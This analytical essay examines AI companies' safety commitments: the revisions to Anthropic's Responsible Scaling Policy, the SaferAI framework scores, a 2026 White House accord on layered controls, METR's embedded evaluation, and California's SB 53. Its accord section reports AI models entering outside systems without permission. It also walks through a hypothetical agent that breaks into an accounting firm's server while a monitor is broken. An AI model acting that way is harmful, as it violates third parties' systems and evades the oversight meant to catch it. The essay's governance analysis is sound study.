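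OpenAI also declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because the company's own reasoning models outperformed it on many tests. The White House wording probably allowed this, but it does not support Google's argument about experimental releases. In both cases, the company decided first whether its promise applied, and outsiders could only object afterward.

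### What became of the pledges after 2024

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI after returning to office in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the companies' commitments. The commitments should still apply by their own terms, since no federal regulations have replaced them. However, the White House, which received them, is no longer likely to complain about a breach. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance argued for putting "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety.

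In March 2025 Anthropic removed the White House commitments from its website. The Midas Project, a watchdog, noticed, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The Midas Project got this public answer within days, apparently without any formal procedure, but only because it was watching the page.

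The Seoul pledges kept more official support for a time. The British government added new signatories to its list on February 7, 2025, just before the deadline for publishing frameworks. Google's reply in August shows that it still accepted the pledges as a standard for its conduct. But Britain did not follow with legislation that year. Peter Kyle, the technology minister, had said in 2024 that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but TIME reported that the government had delayed its plans for AI regulation to align with the Trump administration.

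As of late 2026, nobody appears to have scored the White House commitments again using newer evidence. Rost graded the arrangement as a whole rather than each company's record. Most monitoring has moved to the safety frameworks that the Seoul pledge asked companies to write. In September 2026, the White House and AI companies agreed on a new accord. Anyone checking whether a company is still keeping its 2023 promise to protect model weights would have to gather new evidence, starting with what the company has chosen to publish since.

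## Company safety frameworks that the company can rewrite

At Seoul, each company agreed to write a safety framework, but none agreed to leave it unchanged. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best example of how these frameworks change, because most of its history is public. Anthropic published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

### The promise to pause

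The policy began with AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2. Level 3 was for models that could, for instance, substantially increase the risk of a catastrophic attack. It called for much better protection of model weights and stronger safeguards against misuse.

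In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both, whenever it could build them faster than it could meet the safety rules for their level. It made no exception for ordinary competition, but it could envisage substantially loosening the restrictions in an emergency, if a clearly bad actor such as a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In a footnote, it ruled out relaxing a model's level on the grounds that other companies' models were dangerous too, since that could start a "race to the bottom". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, addressed to the British government, Anthropic calls the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

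Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented the first rewrite, version 2.0, as more flexible, but kept the commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, turned that commitment into a sequence of steps. If a model needed level 3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could first use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also "pause training" of any equally capable model until the required security was in place.

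Version 2.2 also contained an exception, in a footnote to the paragraph on policy changes, that was close to the opposite of the 2023 footnote. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

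### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's plans include keeping its level 3 protections. The demanding requirements for the most capable models became recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

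In an appendix, Anthropic still commits to delay development and release in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

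| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever it could not meet the safety rules for a model's level | It might loosen the restrictions only if a clearly bad actor's recklessness threatened imminent global catastrophe |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Until the required safeguards, or equivalent temporary ones, were in place | It might lower the requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
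| 3.0, February 2026 | If it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals are demonstrably careful and it lags behind them | Determines whether any commitment to delay applies |

Neither commitment applies when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is the case Anthropic was most worried about when it rewrote the policy. The new version also changes what happens when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. In 2025 it had to pause unless it could point to a reckless competitor. Since February 2026 it has had to pause only if it can show that its competitors are far behind or careful. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have the information to tell, so the commitment will probably not apply in many cases.

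Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in a post published the same day. One problem was that its models had come close to some thresholds without clearly passing them. In biology, they passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests were not good evidence that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models came out before such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous results are poor evidence that they should.

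Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the higher levels alone. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

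The last point deserves some credit. A company that wanted to appear to keep its promise could have left the word "pause" in the policy and set the higher levels to match whatever safeguards it had. Outsiders would have found that much harder to detect than an open retreat.

Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the reasoning. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions, and that the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility.

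Anthropic can reply that the 2025 footnote had warned them. But few people would look in a footnote about amendments for an exception to the central promise. Anthropic itself seems to have overlooked it, since the introduction to version 3.0 describes the previous policy as applying "without regard to" whether other developers did the same. The company's own account also makes the complaint about reliance plausible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down.

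Anthropic has since held back a model although no rule clearly required it. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's next frontier model to allow work on new protections. He might extend the delay if safety and security progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the delay as a pause in general release. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

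The delay is decent evidence that a company may still pause after removing a promise to do so. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if pausing were expensive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news and that the announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates. Amodei also decides what counts as satisfactory progress, so an outsider who thinks the model is still unsafe in January will have no published test to cite.

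### Rivals as a reason at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an article on a website critical of the industry, describes it as letting OpenAI loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When OpenAI announced the exception, it said it would use it only if it first confirmed that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards at a more protective level.

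OpenAI's clause is in some ways easier to contest than Anthropic's current policy. Outsiders can check whether a rival has released a model, and OpenAI has to announce that it is using the exception. Anthropic's commitments depend on private judgements about models that its rivals may not have released. But OpenAI alone still decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable and whether the added risk is meaningful.

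These clauses could also reinforce one another. If one company relaxes its safeguards after a careless competitor's release, the next company can cite both. Each could honestly argue that it was adding little to the existing risk, while the total risk kept rising.

Companies can also strengthen their frameworks when they revise them. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, moved to version 2.0 in February 2025 and has strengthened it again since, according to The AI Downside. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepMind relies more than Meta on discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". A company that promises only to consider a safeguard can later decide against it without changing its framework. Its critics would then have no revision to examine, whereas Anthropic's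 critics could compare two versions and find what was missing.

### Who inside Anthropic can object

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose any changes. The board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that also receives the company's risk reports but can't veto changes to the policy.

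The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes amendments to the policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets unclear passages and receives reports that the company has broken the policy. Someone who believes the officer misread a rule would be complaining partly about the person who decides what the rule means.

Anthropic has partly dealt with this problem. Staff can report a possible breach anonymously, and they can send the report to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, protect the person who complained and update the board every quarter. In March 2026 it also published a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Anthropic's procedure is better designed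 than the FDA's procedure for complaints about guidance, which starts with the supervisor of the official involved.

Only staff can use the channel, however, and the public may never hear the outcome. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to release information periodically about internal reports of possible noncompliance, but it dropped that promise by version 3.4. If Anthropic confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, it must tell the board and "may" tell the public. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

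Since version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, setting out the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. If Anthropic defends a decision largely by arguing that other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This requirement is probably the most useful internal check in the policy, because it applies to the argument most likely to excuse weak safeguards.

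Unless someone requests one, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a report only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that the public could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company. They can publish what they like except confidential information, and can criticize how Anthropic treated them. A separate outside review, about once a year, covers whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe. Anthropic did not promise to publish this review. It has also begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's.

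The company has admitted to some breaches. In its public log of the policy, Anthropic (2026) keeps an October 2024 entry listing four shortfalls in the first year:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks specified for testing autonomy without first amending the policy.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, so they could have understated it.
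- Tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin that the policy required.

Outsiders probably could not have discovered most of the four breaches, so Anthropic's disclosure had some value. But Anthropic itself judged that all four posed minimal risk, and it then changed several of the rules. It doubled the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed safety margin, which it said current methods could not reliably establish. The longer interval may well produce better tests, but a regulator that found a company three days late would not normally let the company set its own new deadline.

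The log is also least helpful on the largest change. It links to marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, all relatively small updates, but not for version 3.0. The policy's own change log describes that version only as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the post explaining it. Readers have to compare the two texts to notice, for instance, that the company dropped its promise to publish information about noncompliance reports. The company also dropped a promise to notify the US government when a model needs more than level 2 protection.

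Anthropic keeps a better record of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals introduced in version 3.0 that it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original text of goals it has met or meaningfully changed. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme. The deadline was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic marked the goal complete in October 2026. Anthropic judged its own success, but anyone can check the original goal and deadline.

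### How outsiders scored twelve frameworks

The most detailed comparison of frameworks comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit. Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs the process. The four areas count equally. The criteria come from an earlier proposal to adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Three of the researchers helped write that proposal.

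A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully its framework covered the practice. Commitments worded "we will" scored higher than those worded "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, then two more checked the results for consistency. The researchers published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

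| Company | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 75% |

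The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on each point. This result is the most persuasive because it does not depend on whether an AI developer should be judged like a nuclear plant. Each practice already appears in at least one competitor's framework, so companies can hardly argue that it is impossible to promise. The gap is widest in governance, where seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit and most did not mention a dedicated risk executive.

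As with the White House scores, a low score does not show that a company is careless. Stelling and colleagues also drew on less evidence than Wang and colleagues, because they read only the frameworks and not anything else the companies had published. This helps explain why Meta finished slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, although two other public rankings put DeepMind well ahead. G42, an Emirati company, came third with a framework that SaferAI helped write. The researchers disclose this, but it is a reason to treat G42's rank cautiously.

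The Anthropic score applies to version 2.2. The 2026 rewrite would probably lose points for narrowing the promise to pause and gain some for regular risk reports and outside review, so the overall score might not change much. A similar score would mislead readers who care mainly about the pause.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks may work better as tools for internal learning than for outside accountability. A team learning to manage a new risk needs room to change its tests and often can't specify a safeguard before it has built one, so a phrase such as "as appropriate" is useful to it. The same phrase is nearly useless to an outsider, who needs to know in advance what the company will do in order to check afterward whether it did.

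The researchers also found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. In July 2026, NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported that a new third-party review had similarly found that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. "Quietly" fits the smaller losses in Anthropic's rewrite much better than its decision to drop its general promise to pause, which the company explained at length.

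### Correcting a mistake or escaping a promise

There is a good case for letting companies revise their frameworks freely. In 2023 Anthropic wrote rules for models that did not yet exist, and some of those rules were wrong. Version 1.0 of its framework treated early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for level 3 safeguards. A year later Anthropic concluded that the level of this ability it had first considered did not justify those safeguards, and made it a prompt for further testing instead. A company that could never correct such errors would spend effort on the wrong dangers and have a strong reason to promise very little.

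A company can also revise its framework in response to criticism. After version 3.0 appeared, readers pointed out that its definition of doubled AI progress was ambiguous, and that it was unclear whether Anthropic could still pause when the policy did not require it. Anthropic clarified both points within six weeks, in version 3.1. No procedure required it to respond, and it gave up little by making the changes, but many people who write to a federal agency about its guidance get a less substantial response.

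The argument against letting companies freely revise their frameworks is that a promise to stop at a threshold is easy to keep while the threshold is far away. If a company can change the promise as it nears the threshold, the promise offers the least protection when people need it.

The clearest example is xAI. Its draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version, released in August 2025, left them out. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, according to Stelling and colleagues. xAI did not strictly break a promise, because the thresholds were only in a draft, but removing them after releasing Grok 4 looks bad.

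Anthropic made two changes shortly before it first activated level 3 safeguards, in May 2025. In 2023 it had promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3, but in March 2025 it recorded that it would not keep this commitment, because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. On May 14 it narrowed the level 3 security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. It now excluded all insiders compromised by a state, and any "sophisticated" insider, which Anthropic defined as someone who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights.

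Anthropic called the May change minor. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a clever prompt than through a theft by one of a few employees. That may be right, but the company had known about both dangers for some time and reached this view in the same month that the standard took effect. Rost noted that nobody outside the company could demand a better explanation for this revision.

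The February 2026 rewrite is harder to judge. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would mainly have required level 3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case about the risk of misaligned models, much of which it had just published in another form. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that the company changed the rules to avoid having to follow them. The requirements it could not meet applied at higher thresholds, and the public record doesn't show how close its models were to those thresholds.

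Anthropic writes that it deliberately restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels. An honest company would do this if it realised that it could not keep a promise, rather than wait and break it, but so would a company that simply preferred not to pause.

### A procedure that could tell the two apart

A company escaping a promise can usually find a respectable reason, so asking for reasons is not enough. A better approach is to make it hard for a company to escape a promise by revising its framework, while keeping it easy to correct a mistake.

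Suppose a company could tighten its framework immediately, but any weaker promise took effect only after 90 days and never applied to a model already in training or testing. The company could still replace a badly designed test, losing little by running it for three more months, but weakening the framework would not help it release a particular model already underway. If a rule turned out to be harmful, an independent body such as Anthropic's trust could waive the wait and publish its reasons.

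Anthropic has slightly weakened its commitment to announce policy changes in advance. In version 2.2, it promised to publish a new policy before any change took effect. Since version 3.0, it has promised only to publish "prior to or on" the effective date, so the public may get no advance notice.

Outsiders would also need to know how close the company was to the threshold when it changed the rule, and only someone with access to unreleased models and test results can tell them. Anthropic already has most of the rules this would require, since its process for reviewing risk reports calls for independent reviewers, approval by the trust and freedom to publish disagreements. It could apply the same rules to changes in the policy. The reviewer would only have to decide whether any existing or planned model was likely to trigger the old promise within, say, six months, not whether the change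 was wise.

The company should also publish a marked-up text, list every promise it has removed or weakened with a reason for each, and answer serious objections in writing before the change takes effect. This is a modest version of what FDA does for its important guidance, plus a duty to reply, which FDA's rule lacks. The work would be manageable because a framework runs to a few dozen pages and changes a few times a year. These steps would matter most for complete rewrites, where readers are most likely to miss a change.

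A company could revise this procedure too, so it would be safer if the trust had to consent to any weakening, and safer still if a contract or statute required it. The rules could also discourage strong promises, because a company that expects trouble when it weakens them may choose wording like DeepMind's from the start. It would therefore be sensible to limit the delay to promises about when a company will stop training or withhold a model, and leave it free to change its testing methods.

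Under such rules, Anthropic could still have easily extended its testing interval in 2024. In May 2025 it would have had to protect its first level 3 model against the wider group of insiders or withhold it. In February 2026 it could have made the same argument about acting alone, but an independent reviewer would have reported how close its models were to the levels it could not meet.

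## The 2026 White House accord and its four layers of control

Anthropic wrote its own rules on outside review and board approval. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) accepted a much shorter, shared set of checks by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both made the 2023 White House pledges, did not sign.

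In the accord, "superintelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general, though researchers usually use the word for a system far more capable than any human.

The accord takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. As Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

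1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. *An internal checking team.* Staff check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. *An external auditor or evaluator.* An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work.
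4. *An independent board committee.* Directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company fixes the problems.

The wording on hacking reflects recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

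The accord's only mention of future law is a remark that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and that the companies commit to them regardless. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The 2023 pledges at least included a public report on each significant new model, while the accord's four layers produce reports only for people inside the company.

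### One failure, layer by layer

Suppose a developer uses thousands of AI agents to write software, and a monitoring program alerts an engineer whenever an agent connects to an outside computer. A faulty update stops the program from noticing one type of connection. Over the next three weeks, an agent gets into a small accounting firm's server and copies some files.

The engineers who run the monitoring may not notice a broken alarm, because they also receive no alerts when nothing is wrong. The internal checking team has a better chance of noticing. If it has an agent attempt a forbidden connection, it will see that no alert arrives. It then has to check that someone repairs the program, although the accord sets no deadline for repairs.

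If the team misses the fault, the external evaluator might find it with a similar test. The evaluator only has to judge whether the controls work, so it can report the fault to the board committee but can't order a repair.

The board committee is the accord's best feature. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that hears directly from the staff who give such warnings can ask executives why they ignored them. But the committee depends on what people choose to report. If they report only a minor software fault that engineers have already corrected, the committee may not ask whether an agent escaped while the alarm was off.

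Under the accord, nobody has to tell the accounting firm, the government or the public about the intrusion, though the developer may choose to and a law may sometimes require it. If the firm discovers the intrusion on its own, it can write to the developer, but the board committee doesn't have to consider the letter and nobody has to answer it. The committee fits Bovens's definition of a forum, since directors can question executives and even replace them. But it answers to shareholders, not to the people the developer's models might harm.

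### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on some, which the White House published that evening. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
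| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only whether the company says it has one |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's identity, if the company discloses it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The announcement |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Very little, unless the company publishes the standards |
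| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Only whether the company says the committee met |

These dates improve on the 2023 pledges, which set no deadline for model reports. A company that has not announced a roadmap by New Year's Day will have missed a deadline it accepted.

The dates are also loose. Companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting, and Stan, writing on December 6, notes that the auditors have no set date to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31 and receive its first audit a year later.

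The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Each company has to hire an auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor could spend that month helping write the standards, which might improve them, but it would later be judging its own advice. The board committee may also meet before the standards have been in force long enough for anyone to tell whether they work.

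The auditor's role is somewhat ambiguous. The accord calls for an outsider to assess whether the company's controls work. In the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". This could be loose drafting, but the two jobs differ, because an auditor could run safety tests on a finished model without checking whether anyone responds to the company's alarms.

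The task force is the closest thing the accord has to an outside forum. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael is one of the vice chairs. Anthropic therefore has to discuss its progress with an official whose stated reasons for blacklisting the company looked like a pretext to a federal judge.

The task force persuaded six competitors to accept common dates, and it can ask them in January whether they met those dates. But it is also the companies' partner. At the December meeting, the two sides jointly repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Having reassured the public alongside the companies, the task force may be reluctant to announce that one of them has failed to keep its commitments.

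### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic began work on outside evaluation before the December deadlines. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cited its pledge under the accord and announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangers, now had "employee-like access" to the company. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

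Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic can't veto its conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But Anthropic can redact the evidence. Two METR publications from November 5 show how much difference redaction makes.

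The first is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger from AI that automates AI research. METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and extensive other internal data. It agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. An outside critic could have suspected this but would have had no internal records to check it against.

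The second is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

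Anthropic therefore can't silence METR, but it can remove most of what a reader would need to judge whether METR is right. This is a serious limitation because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it.

Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fairly good reason here, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research might help a less careful rival go faster. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive led to a particular deletion. The same reason would be much weaker for redacting an audit of whether monitoring alarms work.

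METR reduced the problem by publishing a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic could go further by setting an expiry date for each redaction, because details of its October 2026 research will probably be much less useful to rivals a year or two later.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, had argued for greater openness in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra accepts that outsiders generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should be able to read the evidence and form their own view on hard scientific questions rather than have to trust an evaluator's judgement. Publishing the evidence would also help readers tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra allows for some redactions, but the November assessment of research speed seems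 to fall well short of this ideal.

Cotra also doubts that "auditing" is the right model yet, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and no settled methods exist for measuring that risk. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence. The objection applies less to simple controls, such as an alarm that either sounds or doesn't, than to a claim that a model is aligned.

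### Independence and payment

By Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company says pooled or government funding would be better. If all the developers paid into a common fund that hired the evaluators, an evaluator that criticised one of them would be less likely to lose its income. Accenture is probably too big to depend on one contract, but it may still want to keep the client.

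The harshest criticism of METR's role came before the October arrangement. Amodei had proposed in September that every frontier company give embedded evaluators this kind of access, and compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title's question with "No", for three reasons:

- *Social ties.* METR itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic.
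- *Staffing.* Gyges considers METR too small for the job.
- *Authority.* Anthropic can revoke any authority that METR has over it.

The November publications are some evidence against the first objection. METR disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold and told readers how much evidence the company had removed, which a captured evaluator would have been tempted to leave out. But friendship could still affect how METR interprets ambiguous evidence, and the redactions make that hard to detect.

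Gyges is right about authority. A bank supervisor works for a government that can fine the bank or restrict its business, and the bank can't ask the supervisor to leave. METR can publish a criticism, but Anthropic decides what to do about it and whether METR stays. Anthropic would do some damage to its reputation by expelling an evaluator it had welcomed so publicly. That probably protects METR from being thrown out over one unfavourable report, but METR has no legal right to stay.

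METR's published work also covers only part of what the accord calls for. Both November publications were about the risks of automated AI research, but the accord's evaluator should assess whether the company's controls work.

### What the other signatories have arranged

The other five companies have the same deadline for hiring an auditor, and several already work with outside testers. METR investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and published an appendix on its methods with the report, but not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as the report's authors can. That investigation covered one past incident, while the team at Anthropic has continuing access and might notice a problem earlier.

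Google, OpenAI and xAI also have voluntary testing agreements with the federal center at NIST, and Google has named three private testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro. These arrangements mostly cover what a model can do. A tester might find that a model is good at hacking without learning whether the developer would notice if the model hacked someone. To count an existing tester as its auditor under the accord, a company would need to give that tester access to its monitoring systems and records as well as to the model.

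The board committees will probably differ too. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can in effect choose the directors, so a committee there could be formally independent and still find it hard to overrule him.

### Whether companies can police themselves

The administration presents the accord as evidence that the industry can govern itself. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that "safety is how trust is earned". Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident that AI works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

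This view has some merit, since a developer whose agents break into other people's computers will lose customers, and its own engineers understand its systems better than any regulator does. But customers can only punish failures they hear about. In the accounting firm's case, the developer could keep the intrusion secret without violating the accord, so its reputation would give it little reason to do better.

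Speed is a stronger argument for the accord. The companies signed it about two months after the attack on Hugging Face and agreed on deadlines two months after that. Congress would probably have taken longer. The layers also seem sensible, and a future law could build on them.

The main criticism is that the accord names no penalty for breaking it and gives no outsider the right to complain. If a company has no auditor on January 1, the White House could criticise it in public or buy AI from another company. Either response would depend on officials who have presented the accord as a success. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor could be sued for deception, but one that openly missed the deadline probably would not be.

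Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that unless Congress acts on AI, states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens.

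Developers could fix part of the problem without a new law. Each could publish its auditor's name, what the auditor examined, when the audit ended and how many of the problems found remain unfixed. Each could also let outsiders write to its board committee, with a promise of a reasoned answer within, say, 60 days. The accounting firm would then have someone to ask about its files, and the developer would not have to reveal anything about how it builds its models.

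## Regulators that hold OpenAI to its own published words

A company that signs the White House accord breaks no law merely by ignoring it. But since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Laws against deception also cover promises that no statute required. In 2026 OpenAI was accused of violating both SB 53 and laws against deception.

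### What SB 53 requires

The text of the act, copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates:

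- *Framework.* The developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It has to cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using the company's own models internally.
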